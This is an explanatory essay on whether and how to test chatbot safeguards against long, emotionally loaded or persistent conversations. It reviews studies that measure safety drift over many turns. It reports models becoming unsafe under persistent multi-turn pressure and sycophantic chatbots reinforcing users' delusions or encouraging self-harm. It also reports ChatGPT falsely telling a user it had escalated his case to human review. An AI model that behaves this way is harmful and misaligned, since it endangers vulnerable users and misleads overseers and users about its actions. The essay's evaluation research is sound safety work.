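# Whether to test AI safeguards against sustained psychological pressure, and how

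## What a sustained psychological campaign is, and what ordinary safety tests cover

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and then write replies to the text they receive. Developers test these models for safety before release, typically by sending a single message that openly asks for something harmful and checking whether the model complies. But people often talk to chatbots for hours, tell them about their marriages and illnesses, and come back the next day. A model's behaviour can shift over such a long conversation.

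A *sustained psychological campaign* is a long conversation that brings about such a shift through rapport, emotion or claims about the model's identity. Despite the name, it need not be planned. A lonely or frightened user can exert the same pressure while wanting only company from the model.

### Safeguards and the tests that probe them

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a *safeguard* as a protective measure intended to prevent an AI system from causing harm. A consumer chatbot usually has several. Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes its own in a post on user well-being. Training rewards the model for appropriate answers, and a system prompt gives it standing instructions before the conversation starts. A classifier, a small separate model, scans live conversations and shows a banner with helplines when it detects a user who may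 be at risk.

Any of these can fail while the others hold, so a test result depends on which of them the tester switched on. Anthropic's September 2026 system card (the technical report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Fable 5.1 therefore gives most results twice, once for the model alone and once with the system prompt from Anthropic's consumer site, claude.ai.

A *turn* is one user message and the model's reply, and a *short test* covers one or a few turns. In Anthropic's single-turn test, for example, the company sends the model harmful prompts from 16 policy areas in seven languages and reports the share of replies that did not help with the harm. Many of these prompts are *overt requests*, whose harmful aim is plain from the message alone. A second set of prompts asks legitimate questions about the same sensitive subjects. The company counts refusals on this set because a model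 that refused everything would get a perfect score on the first. On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 gave harmless replies to 99.53% of the harmful prompts and refused 0.34% of the legitimate ones.

A *judge* decides which replies count as harmless by scoring them against a written standard. The judge can be a person but, at this scale, is more often another language model. The scores depend heavily on the standard. In one case from the system card, the model declined to name an injection dose and then explained how to make injecting safer. Anthropic deliberately grades strictly and flagged many replies of this type, even ones that discouraged drug use.

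*Red-teaming* means trying to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses. It is less regimented, since red-teamers can change their approach as they go. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, spent about 74 hours trying to get working software exploits out of Fable 5.1.

Anthropic also runs tests over several turns. Its policy experts write a persona with goals and tactics, and an older Claude model plays that person as a *simulated user*. The tested model passes only if it behaves appropriately throughout the conversation. But most safety evaluations still use individual prompts, and multi-turn benchmarks commonly stop after three to ten turns, as Salmani and Lewis (2026) note in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*. Comparing turn counts across studies takes some care, because Salmani and Lewis number every message separately. Their longest conversations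 reach a "depth" of 101 but have 51 turns.

A *long-conversation test* is a safety test in which the earlier conversation is part of what is being tested. Ten turns can be enough if the first nine affect the result.

### Why earlier turns affect later ones

A language model rereads a chat before each reply instead of remembering it as a person would. Anthropic's developer documentation describes its interface as stateless, which means that the program connecting to the model has to resend the full conversation with each new message. Before its 60th reply, the model reads 60 messages from the user and 59 that it apparently wrote itself.

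The latest question is then a small part of what the model is responding to. If its earlier replies were affectionate, or conceded that the user's doctors are useless, those replies are still in the input, and the model can easily continue in the same vein. Anthropic's post compares the difficulty of changing course to steering a ship that is already moving. Salmani and Lewis suggest that models may tend to go along with positions the user has taken and may attend unevenly to different parts of a long text, but their experiments do not isolate either mechanism. The neutral word for the result is *drift*, a change in a model's behaviour or stated views as a conversation gets longer.

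The same design means that the earlier replies do not have to come from the tested model, according to Anthropic's *Messages examples*. A tester can place an existing conversation, called a *replayed transcript*, before a test message, and the model will treat it as its own past. To test whether a newer model can recover, Anthropic uses real conversations that users shared through a feedback button, including some that older Claude models handled badly.

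### Length, rapport and identity

A campaign usually mixes length, emotional rapport and identity reframing. Each also occurs on its own, and there is no particular reason to think they work the same way.

A conversation can be long without applying any emotional pressure, as when a user spends sixty turns fixing a spreadsheet. Salmani and Lewis come fairly close to studying length without the other two elements. Their simulated user pursued one harmful request over many turns without trying to change the model's persona, and the model's replies still became less safe. They acknowledge that this does not isolate length, because the repeated requests and the model's own earlier answers accumulate along with the turns.

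Emotional rapport means warmth, confidences, gratitude and a feeling of closeness, and it can appear in the first message. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark in *EUDAIMONIA* from the opening messages of real ChatGPT conversations, about two thirds of them rewritten. In their lead example, Claude Sonnet 4 answers a single emotionally loaded message by presenting itself as the one person who understands the user's work.

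*Identity reframing* means telling a model that its usual character is false or imposed and that another self should answer. A user can try this immediately, without first befriending the model. In role-play, the user openly asks the model to play a part, whereas in identity reframing the user claims that the model's ordinary conduct, including its refusals, is the part. Role-play is a legitimate use, and the design code behind EUDAIMONIA explicitly allows an informed adult to ask for it. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice, since a long role-play may gradually turn into the claim that the character was real all along.

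### Two kinds of user

A deliberate manipulator wants something the model would refuse if asked plainly, and uses warmth or persistence to get it. A distressed or deluded user has no such plan, but the pressure can still build, as Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) describe in *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*. A user believes that his neighbours are watching him. The chatbot treats the belief as reasonable, so he feels understood and shares a more elaborate version. The chatbot agrees again, and his conviction hardens. The chatbot contributes validation and warmth to this loop, which safety guidelines normally encourage.

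Tactics don't distinguish the two users very well. In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) simulated two styles of patient. One repeatedly seeks comfort while their troubles slowly get worse. The other watches for any softening in the replies, immediately asks for more when it comes, and adjusts after a refusal. The second style looks like an attack, but Cheng and colleagues use it to represent patients with trauma, addiction or paranoia, who may press hard because they are desperate.

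The two cases differ in who could be harmed. A manipulator may want something dangerous to other people, and a firm refusal does little harm. A distressed user is the person at risk, and a refusal or a sudden chill in tone can hurt them. *Over-restriction* means refusing, lecturing, diagnosing or turning cold when the conversation was legitimate. It also affects the many people who have long, warm conversations with a chatbot and are neither manipulating it nor in trouble.

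Bengio and colleagues use "human autonomy" to mean a person's capacity to form their own views and aims, and to act on them, without undue outside pressure. A chatbot damages that capacity when it gradually replaces a user's judgement with its own agreement, and also when it treats an adult's unusual choices as symptoms.

### The same question at turn 1 and at turn 60

A user might want to stop taking a prescribed medication and seek the chatbot's approval. Weilnhammer and colleagues' simulated users may ask permission for risky actions, including stopping medication. The two conversations here are fictional.

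In the first, the user opens a new chat, says she wants to stop her medication, and asks the model to agree that this is fine. The model says it can't approve that. It asks what has been bothering her about the medication, explains that stopping some drugs suddenly can be risky, and suggests she speak to the prescriber before changing anything. A judge marks this reply as a pass.

In the second conversation, she asks for approval in exactly the same words as in the first, but at turn 60. She first wanted help with a letter. Around turn 20, she mentioned side effects and a doctor who never listens, and the model responded sympathetically. By turn 40, she was telling the model that it understood her better than anyone at the clinic, and it thanked her and promised that it would always be there. Neither of them had yet raised the idea of stopping.

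The model might give the same careful reply. Or it might write that she knows her own body best and that it will support whatever she decides. After sixty turns like these, that amounts to the approval she was looking for. A short test includes only the first conversation, so it doesn't show which reply the model would give here.

Even if the reply at turn 60 is flawless, something may still have gone wrong, because she has spent about forty turns getting used to bringing her medical worries to a chatbot instead of a doctor, and the chatbot encouraged it. Cheng and colleagues single out the promise to always be there as the kind of small phrase that matters a lot to a vulnerable person. A judge who reads only the last reply won't see that promise.

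She is still entitled to ask her question, and the decision about her treatment is hers. A good reply at turn 60 has the same substance as a good reply at turn 1, and it can be just as kind.

### Forbidden content and relational harm

Approving the plan and encouraging the reliance are different kinds of failure. The approval is *forbidden content*, something the model should not write and a judge can find by reading one reply. The reliance is a *relational harm*, which grows out of the relationship between user and chatbot. Other relational harms include emotional dependence and reinforced delusions.

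In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction for AI companions, chatbots that play a friend or a romantic partner. Their 13 categories of harm include general ones, such as hate speech and sexual content, and relational ones, such as manipulation, control and disregard for the user. They argue that mainstream benchmarks and filters mostly target the general kind. Weilnhammer and colleagues similarly find that evaluators in mental-health testing concentrate on overt violations and rarely measure anything less overt.

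One of their illustrations shows why the second kind is hard to catch. A user with obsessive-compulsive disorder asks whether something is contaminated. The chatbot reassures him, he feels better for a while, and he asks again. Each reply would look kind and probably accurate on its own, but the repeated reassurance keeps the compulsion going, and a judge can see that only by reading the replies together.

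Short tests can still pick up early signs of relational harm, even in a single reply. Huang and colleagues scored 26 models on their replies to opening messages alone, checking for things like unsolicited flattery, claims to have feelings, and offers to stand in for human relationships. Even the best model, Grok-4.7, failed 13.8% of the checks. They chose messages that earlier models had handled badly, so the figure doesn't measure how often this happens in everyday use. Other failures take longer to appear. In Liao and colleagues' seven-turn tests, only 16.42% of the conversations that went wrong did so at the first reply. Huang and colleagues also left out the parts of their design code that concern long-term interaction, because one reply is not enough to judge them.

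Forbidden content does not always fit into one reply. In Anthropic's test for influence operations, the simulated user gradually reveals a deceptive purpose, and the harmful help can look like ordinary work such as editing copy or debugging code.

Dependence also cannot be observed in tests with simulated users, however long the tests run, because a simulated user cannot become dependent. A judge can score conduct by the model that seems likely to foster dependence in a real user, but this is weaker evidence than observing the harm itself.

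### The question to decide

Long-conversation tests would not make the short ones redundant. Developers can run short tests quickly across many subjects and languages, and these tests can catch a model that gives dangerous instructions in its first reply, without any campaign. They also still find problems. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave harmless replies to 94.67% of the harmful prompts, almost two percentage points below Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic traced most of the gap to replies about illegal drugs. Developers and auditors have to decide whether to add long-conversation tests to the tests of overt requests, given the cost of the extra tests and the risk that training a model to pass them makes it colder to everybody.

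## Whether passing a short test predicts safe behaviour in a long conversation

If short tests reliably predicted how a model behaves in long conversations, long tests would be unnecessary. The evidence so far suggests that short tests rank models in roughly the right order but give a badly wrong estimate of how often they fail in long conversations. If so, the model with the fewest failures on single messages will probably also have among the fewest after two hours of talk, but a developer who sees one failure in a hundred short tests can't use that rate to estimate how many long conversations will go wrong.

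OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a post about ChatGPT users in crisis, that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly give a hotline number when someone first mentions suicide but, many messages later, write something its safeguards should have prevented. The post gives no figures for how long a conversation has to be before this happens, or how often it does.

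### Fifty-one replies to a persistent user

Salmani and Lewis supply some figures, though for other models. They tested three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A simulated user pursued one of two harmful aims, getting medical advice that should come from a clinician or getting information about building weapons. The simulated user ran on the same model it was pressing, with different instructions, so neither side was more capable. A classifier, Llama Guard 4, labelled each reply safe or unsafe.

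In a first experiment, they explored every branch of a short conversation. The model wrote two alternative replies to the opening message, the simulated user wrote two responses to each of those, and so on up to the model's sixth reply. They repeated this ten times for each model and aim. The number of branches doubles with every message, which makes the method hopeless for long conversations. For those, Salmani and Lewis followed single paths up to the 51st reply, with 2,500 conversations for each model and aim. (In their numbering, the 6th and 51st replies are depths 11 and 101.)

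| Model | Harmful aim | Safe at 1st reply | Safe at 6th reply | Safe at 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Gemma-4-26B | medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

On the weapons aim, all three models would have scored perfectly on a test of first replies. By the 51st reply, each was producing more unsafe replies than safe ones. On the medical aim, Llama started ten points ahead of GPT-OSS and finished six points behind it, although a gap that small doesn't mean much and Salmani and Lewis did not set out to rank the models.

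GPT-OSS lost 62 points on the weapons aim over the whole conversation, 45 of them by the sixth reply. A six-turn test would have revealed the problem but understated its size.

The decline doesn't seem to come from increasingly blatant requests by the simulated user. Salmani and Lewis ran the judge on the user's messages as well, and from roughly the 15th to the 20th reply onwards it labelled about half or more of them safe, while the model's replies went on getting worse. As they point out, though, a mild follow-up question can still serve the original harmful aim, and the judge may miss that.

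The results are also uncertain because they come from only two opening requests, and a different judge might have labelled some replies differently. The hostile conversation before each reply may also have affected the judge's labels. The simulated user relied on persistence alone, so the results are weak evidence about a user like the woman with the medication question, who was warm throughout and asked only once.

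### More chances to fail

A sceptic might object that long conversations look dangerous only because they contain more replies. If a model has a small chance of giving an unsafe reply each time it answers, more answers will mean more unsafe replies, even if that chance stays the same throughout.

To test this objection, we need the *failure hazard*, which is the chance that a model fails at a given turn, given that it has not failed before. Suppose the hazard is 2% at every turn. The model then passes 98% of single-turn tests. Its chance of getting through fifty turns without a failure is 0.98 multiplied by itself fifty times, or about 36%. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

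1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64.

A model with a constant 2% chance of an unsafe reply at each turn would still give at least one in 64% of fifty-turn conversations. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on multi-turn safety, includes a more general version of this argument. The chance of at least one unsafe reply can be no higher than the sum of the chances at each turn. Here that sum is 50 × 2%, or 100%, so the limit is not very informative. The exact figure depends on the chance of an unsafe reply at each turn, given that there hasn't been one already.

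If the hazard were constant, the sceptic would be right in an important sense, because a short test would contain everything needed to predict the long conversation. But the test would have to be very precise. With a hazard of 0.5% per turn, the model fails in 22% of fifty-turn conversations. With 1% it fails in 39%, and with 2% in 64%. Distinguishing a 1% failure rate from a 2% one takes thousands of test messages. The calculation also assumes that the model could fail on every turn, whereas most turns in an ordinary conversation, such as one about a spreadsheet, give it no occasion to.

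The bigger problem is that the hazard may change during a conversation. Three hypothetical models might each have a hazard of 2% per turn for the first ten turns. Each would fail 18% of ten-turn tests, so a tester couldn't tell them apart. If the hazard then stays at 2%, 64% of fifty-turn conversations fail. If it rises to 6% from the eleventh turn, 93% fail, and if it drops to 0.5%, only 33% do. Any test that stops before the hazard changes will miss such differences.

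A tester can find out what the hazard does by recording the turn at which each conversation first fails. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), a paper on models that handle images as well as text, does this with a method from medical statistics, where researchers use it to follow how long patients survive. At each turn, divide the number of conversations that fail there by the number that were still safe just before. That is the hazard, h. The share of conversations that survive to turn t is then

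S(t) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₜ).

The *SaFeR-Steer* conversations run for ten turns. A conversation that is still safe at the end counts as safe through turn ten, with no assumption about later turns. The model with extra safety training failed later than the original or not at all, while the share of the original's conversations that were still safe often fell below 50%.

### Replies after the first failure

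Salmani and Lewis did not use this method. They report that 38% of GPT-OSS's 51st replies were safe, but they included conversations that had already failed at the third or fourth reply, so the figure is harder to interpret than it looks.

If the model with a constant 2% hazard never gives another safe reply after its first failure, its share of safe replies falls from 98% at the first turn to 36% at the 51st. That final figure is well within Salmani and Lewis's range, but the decline comes from accumulated failures, since the model's risk of a first failure stays at 2% per turn.

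A constant 2% hazard doesn't fit the rest of the table, because it would leave 89% of replies safe at the sixth turn. The table doesn't show a steadily rising hazard either. If GPT-OSS never recovered from a failure on the weapons aim, its hazard must have been close to zero at the first reply, about 11% per reply over the next five, and under 1% over the last 45. On that reading, a conversation with no failure in the first six replies was fairly safe from then on. If the model sometimes recovered, many other patterns would fit the same percentages.

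The first-reply score still failed to predict safety later in the conversation. Even if rounding hid a failure rate of 0.5% behind the perfect score, at least 77% of the 51st replies would have been safe had the risk of failure stayed at 0.5% per reply. Only 38% were. The risk per reply must therefore have risen at some point after the first reply, even if it later fell again.

*TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026) reports enough detail to calculate the hazard directly over three turns. In each of its 500 scenarios, a user with a serious medical problem says they will treat themselves and asks which medication to use. Two follow-up messages ask for the same thing in other words, for instance as a general question about what people usually take. The messages were fixed in advance and did not escalate. Eight models went through all 500 scenarios, for a total of 4,000 conversations. The judge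 marked a reply unsafe if it gave the user something to act on, even alongside a warning.

The hazard rose from 26% at the first reply to 54% at the second, then fell to 17% at the third. At the first reply, 1,054 of the 4,000 conversations failed. Of the 2,915 conversations with a fully safe first reply, 1,565 failed at the second. (Jamil and Schmitt exclude another 31 with a borderline first reply from this count.) Of the 1,350 that remained, 224 failed at the third.

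The share of all replies that were unsafe rose from 26% at the first reply to 63% at the second, then fell only to 53% at the third, even though the third message was much less likely than the second to turn a safe conversation unsafe. The 53% consists mostly of conversations that were already unsafe at the second reply and stayed that way. Of the 2,521 conversations that were unsafe at the second reply, 495 returned to a safe answer at the third.

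The drop to 17% could have happened without any model becoming steadier, because the weakest models had few unfailed conversations left by the third message. Gemini 2.5 Pro eventually failed in 96% of the conversations it had begun safely, while Grok 4.3 failed in 24%, so a disproportionate share of the remaining conversations were Grok's. The same effect can make the simple fifty-turn calculation wrong. If half of all conversations have a 4% chance of failing at each turn and the other half have none, the average failure rate at the first turn is 2%, but only about 44% of the conversations fail within fifty turns. A single average from a short test can therefore overstate or understate the risk in a long conversation.

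The jump at the second message also has more than one possible cause, because the wording changed along with the position in the conversation. The new wording might have drawn more unsafe replies at any point. Jamil and Schmitt note that the pattern is consistent with models giving too little weight to what the user said earlier, but that their test does not identify the mechanism. Their labels seem reliable, since two physicians independently labelled 400 of the conversations and the automated judge matched their agreed labels for 94.3% of the replies. The judge's errors tended to be missed failures, so the true failure rates are probably somewhat higher.

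### Whether models keep their rank

A developer or buyer choosing between models might not need a precise failure rate. Short tests are enough for that choice if the model that is safest on them is also the safest in long conversations.

Jamil and Schmitt ranked the eight models by how often the first reply was unsafe, and then by how often a conversation with a safe first reply later failed. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation. Of the 28 pairs of models, 24 kept the same order. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026), a benchmark about risks to teenagers, reports a similar result. Its single-turn and multi-turn scores correlate at 0.73, but some models changed rank considerably. GLM-4-32B rose from sixth place to first, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite dropped from third to eighth. The two parts of that benchmark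 cover somewhat different material, so the extra turns don't explain all of the changes in rank.

These fairly strong correlations suggest that short tests have some predictive value. A model that does very badly on single messages is unlikely to do well in conversations. But both studies include some weak models, which makes a high correlation easier to get. In practice, the choice is usually between models with similar short-test scores, and those scores may not predict which model will be safer in a conversation. For example, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave unsafe first replies in 20.4% and 20.0% of the TAF-MED scenarios. Among the conversations they had begun safely, GPT-5.4 then failed in 67.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 in 48.5%.

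In the studies so far, every model got worse, though some more than others.

### When earlier conversation makes a model safer

Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, found the opposite in two models. They replayed a transcript of a user developing delusions while talking to a chatbot, to see how such a conversation affects the next reply.

One of the researchers made the transcript by playing Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man, in a long conversation with GPT-5.0 Instant. Lee comes to believe that the world is a computer simulation. The chatbot goes along with it, takes the name Anima, claims to be conscious and helps him keep a log of the evidence. The conversation has 116 turns and about 30,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read. The paper does not define "turn". If a turn is a single message, as in Salmani and Lewis's numbering, the transcript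 has 58 turns in the sense used here.

Nicholls and colleagues then sent test messages to five models with no earlier conversation, after the first 50 turns, and after all 116. Twelve messages were used in all three conditions. In them, among other things, Lee asks for support in stopping his medication, and asks whether to hide his beliefs from his psychiatrist and how to cut off his family. Four more messages made sense only after the full transcript. Human coders scored each reply from 0 to 3 on four kinds of risky behaviour, such as accepting the delusion as true or adding to it, and on four kinds of safe behaviour, such as questioning the belief or suggesting outside help. The coders did not know which model had written each reply. Where three coders scored the same replies, their agreement was good.

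| Model | Mean risk (0–3) | Mean safety (0–3) | Significant change with more context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | none |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | risk rose |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 | risk rose, safety fell |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | safety rose |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | risk fell, safety rose |

GPT-4o's safety declined most clearly. Its risk score was 0.77 with no earlier conversation, 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after 116. Gemini's rose from 0.90 to 2.08 over the full range. Among the less safe models, Grok was an exception to this pattern, largely because it already scored 1.65 on the first message and had little room to get worse. A short test would have been enough to identify it as dangerous.

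Gemini's replies about the medication show the decline. With no earlier conversation, it told Lee to involve his prescriber and warned him that seeing patterns others miss can be a sign of an approaching crisis. After 50 turns, it still urged him to keep taking the medication, but said this would protect his ability to catalogue glitches in the simulation. A judge who checked only whether the model advised him to stay on his medication would pass both replies.

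Over the same 50 turns, GPT-5.2 Instant's safety score rose from 1.71 to 2.71 and its risk score fell from 0.33 to almost zero. When Lee opened by asking it to design experiments that would prove the world was a simulation, it rejected the theory but still suggested some tests of perception. After 50 turns, it refused and told him that his interpretations were becoming fixed in a way that could put him at risk. Nicholls and colleagues suggest that without any history, the model knew little about Lee and tended to read his messages as philosophy or metaphor, whereas the transcript gave it evidence that he was ill.

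Claude Opus 4.5 also intervened more strongly, often by stopping the conversation, apologising for the part it seemed to have played and urging Lee to contact someone he knew. Its safety score rose from 1.96 to 2.79 after 50 turns, then fell to 2.47 after 116, though the fall was not statistically significant. A few of its replies to the full transcript were worse than the averages suggest, including one in which it resumed the role of Anima while telling Lee to get help.

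For GPT-5.2 Instant and Claude, a short test would have been too pessimistic. For GPT-4o and Gemini it would have been too optimistic.

The study is small. Each model answered each message once per condition, and the statistical comparisons rest on the twelve shared messages. To check whether single answers were representative, the researchers generated five extra replies in each of two cases. Claude's replies were all alike, while four of Grok's were harmful and the fifth was hedged. The coders also knew how much conversation had come before each reply, which could have influenced their scores.

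The conditions differed in content as well as length. By turn 116, Lee was more grandiose and more dependent than at turn 50, and the chatbot had declared itself conscious. Nicholls and colleagues doubt that an equally long but unremarkable conversation would have caused the same harm.

They also point out that none of the five models had written the transcript. This made the comparison fair, because every model faced the same history, but the test therefore measures how well a model recovers from a conversation that has already gone wrong. A model might do this well and still let its own conversations go wrong. Salmani and Lewis's models were reading their own earlier replies. This may be partly why all of them got worse, along with their smaller size and the openly harmful aims. No one has run the same models through both kinds of test, so it is hard to say how much each factor matters.

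### OpenAI's later figures

Nicholls and colleagues collected their replies in December 2025, and OpenAI has changed ChatGPT since. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published in May, describes new training to help the model notice risks that emerge gradually. In the company's tests of long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for possible harm to others. OpenAI also introduced short notes that carry serious safety concerns from one conversation to another. It said that recognising risks that become clear only over time remains a difficult, long-term challenge.

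The improvement could be large, but the percentages are hard to interpret because OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates. A 50% improvement might mean going from 40% safe responses to 60%, or from 60% to 90%. The tests are internal and use deliberately difficult cases, and the post doesn't compare the results with those from short conversations on the same subjects. So the figures don't show whether ChatGPT's safeguards are still weaker in long conversations than in short ones, as OpenAI said they were in 2025.

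It is risky to rely on results from an older model. By May 2026, the default model in ChatGPT was GPT-5.5 Instant, and what Nicholls and colleagues found about GPT-5.2 Instant may not apply to it. In their study, two models from the same company changed in opposite directions over a long conversation. The risk scores of GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 Instant were 0.44 points apart with no earlier conversation and 1.46 points apart after 50 turns. The first pair of scores correctly identified the safer model but would not have shown that one model would get worse and the other better, so how a new model changes over a long conversation has to be measured.

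## Arguments for and against spending test effort on long conversations

Measuring how each new model changes over a long conversation takes computing power and a lot of staff time, which a developer could use for other tests. The main reason to do it is that people have come to harm in long conversations with chatbots. The evidence for this is solid, but there is only poor evidence on how many people it happens to.

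### Nineteen people who came to harm

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed the chat logs of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that using a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, an average of more than 20,000 messages per person. One participant came to believe that AI was sentient and that OpenAI was committing genocide, and died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Stanford HAI's *AI's Delusional Spirals and What to Do About Them*, an account from the university where most of the team works, also mentions ruined relationships and careers.

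The team defined 28 things that a user or chatbot might do in a message and used a Gemini model to label every message. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, meaning that they agreed with the user, affirmed them or built them up. (The figure is more than 80% in the paper's introduction, but 70% in its chart and in Moore and colleagues' own summary.) This figure overstates the problem, because the category includes restating what the user has just said to show understanding, which good counsellors also do. Restatements made up 36.3% of the chatbots' messages. The 37.5% of messages in which the chatbot told users that they or their ideas had grand significance are harder to excuse.

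Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%, or about seven. Users expressed thoughts of violence against other people in another 82 messages. The chatbot discouraged violence in 16.7% of these cases and encouraged it in 33.3%. The paper's text gives 17% for encouragement and doesn't explain the difference, but even 17% is about 14 messages.

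These percentages are not estimates of how often chatbots harm people. Moore and colleagues found their participants through a survey about chatbots and unintended harm, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and journalists. They then excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion. The same 19 people could have come forward whether a thousand users had been harmed in this way or a million.

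The study also has no comparison group. It measures how much chatbots flattered people who came to harm, so a developer cannot use it to estimate what share of flattered users come to harm. Suppose a chatbot heavily flatters 100,000 people, and 19 of those who become deluded volunteer for the study. The results would look the same whether 19 or 19,000 people had become deluded. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is not representative and that much of what they labelled also occurs in healthy conversations.

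The logs are still good evidence that these failures exist, and they suggest what a test conversation should contain. They also suggest that length may not be the whole problem. Half of the conversations had no more than 14 messages, or about seven turns. The average was about 82 messages, or 41 turns, so a minority of very long conversations must account for much of the material. Participants also carried the relationship from one chat to the next, which a test of one long conversation covers only in part. One participant had the chatbot write a message to preserve its personality, then pasted it into new conversations.

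Conversations continued more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, as they did after other messages. The logs don't show whether affection keeps people talking or people who talk for hours are more likely to become affectionate. The logs are also dated, since 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced as ChatGPT's default.

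### A million words with ChatGPT

In one such conversation in May 2025, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, that he had discovered a powerful new kind of mathematics and that the fate of the world depended on him. Nolan (2025) reports in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly* that he believed this for about three weeks, over some 300 hours of conversation. He stopped believing it with the help of another chatbot, Google's Gemini. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, then read the transcripts, which run to more than a million words, with Brooks's permission.

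No developer will test conversations of that length, but the trouble started much earlier. Toronto Life's *Man vs Machine* reports that 36 messages, or about 18 turns, after Brooks first asked about pi, ChatGPT told him he was saying what some of the most advanced thinkers were "only beginning to whisper". A twenty-turn test of this conversation would have included that clear warning sign, which a ten-turn test would have missed.

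When Brooks realised what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report it to OpenAI. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), Adler describes how ChatGPT repeatedly assured him that it had escalated the conversation for human review, although it had no means of doing so. This failure might also have happened in a short conversation. Adler recommends that companies regularly test whether their chatbots are honest about their own abilities, and a short test could do that with little effort.

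Some of the failures were in OpenAI's support and monitoring rather than in the model. Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support staff several times about the psychological harm, and their first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. Testing the model before release would not have improved how staff handled his emails. Adler also told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers that could detect ChatGPT over-validating Brooks, but that nobody had connected them to any action. A company in that position might do more good by spending its next dollar on monitoring and support than on testing. OpenAI responded that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since strengthened its safeguards.

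### Half a million people a week, perhaps

The closest thing to a population figure is OpenAI's estimate, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), that about 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT then had 800 million weekly users, according to Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis*, so that is about 560,000 people.

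OpenAI's 0.07% figure is very sensitive to detection errors. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, a test that catches every case but wrongly flags 1% of healthy people will flag 100 ill people and almost 10,000 healthy ones in a population of a million. Similarly, false positives alone could produce the 0.07% figure if the detector wrongly flagged seven in every 10,000 healthy users. The detector will also miss people who hide their symptoms or describe them indirectly. OpenAI calls the figure an initial estimate that may change materially.

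Even if the estimate were perfectly accurate, it would not measure how many people ChatGPT had harmed. People with psychosis use chatbots just as other people do, and the estimate includes them however good or bad the reply was. It also covers only one week, so the share over a year will be higher if different people show signs in different weeks.

Adler, quoted on the Santa Clara page, warns that AI companies are more inclined to publish results that reflect well on them. Futurism's *Move Fast and Break Teens* reports that he also criticised OpenAI for giving no rates from earlier months. Without those rates, nobody outside the company can tell whether the problem was growing or shrinking.

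The estimate is still useful for planning because it gives a rough idea of how many vulnerable people a failure could reach. If ChatGPT encouraged a false belief in one of every hundred users in this group, that would be 5,600 people a week. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, though the two groups overlap somewhat. These situations are a small share of use, but they involve too many people for a developer with hundreds of millions of users to ignore.

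OpenAI evidently thinks long tests are worth some effort. The same post describes a new set of difficult long conversations about suicide and self-harm, on which OpenAI's latest models "maintained over 95% reliability". The post doesn't define reliability or give the number of turns, so outsiders can conclude little from the score.

### Whether weapons should come first

Some argue that testers should spend their next hour on overt requests for weapons help, because a person who gets working help with a biological weapon could kill thousands, while a delusional conversation mostly harms one person and the people around them. The point about severity is right, since a failure that is a thousand times worse than another matters just as much even when it happens a thousand times less often.

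The objection justifies giving weapons priority over companionship or delusion, but it doesn't justify testing weapons only with short messages, because someone who wants a weapon can keep talking too. In Salmani and Lewis's tests, the models' first replies about weapons were all safe, but by the 51st reply most were unsafe. Those models were small, and a reply that a judge labels "unsafe" wouldn't necessarily help anyone build a weapon. Even so, the result is a good reason to spend part of the weapons testing budget on long conversations.

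Short tests also have diminishing returns. A developer who has sent ten thousand varied weapons requests without a failure will learn little from another thousand of the same kind.

### What filters can and cannot catch

A filter that checks the model's output can block instructions for making a nerve agent whether the user asked for them outright or spent fifty turns befriending the model, because the instructions are the same either way. A developer with a good filter therefore has less reason to test every psychological route to forbidden content.

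This objection is strong, but open-weight models can run without the developer's filter, and harmful help can be spread across several replies that each look innocent. For a hosted model, a modest number of long tests with the filter switched on should show whether the filter still works late in a conversation.

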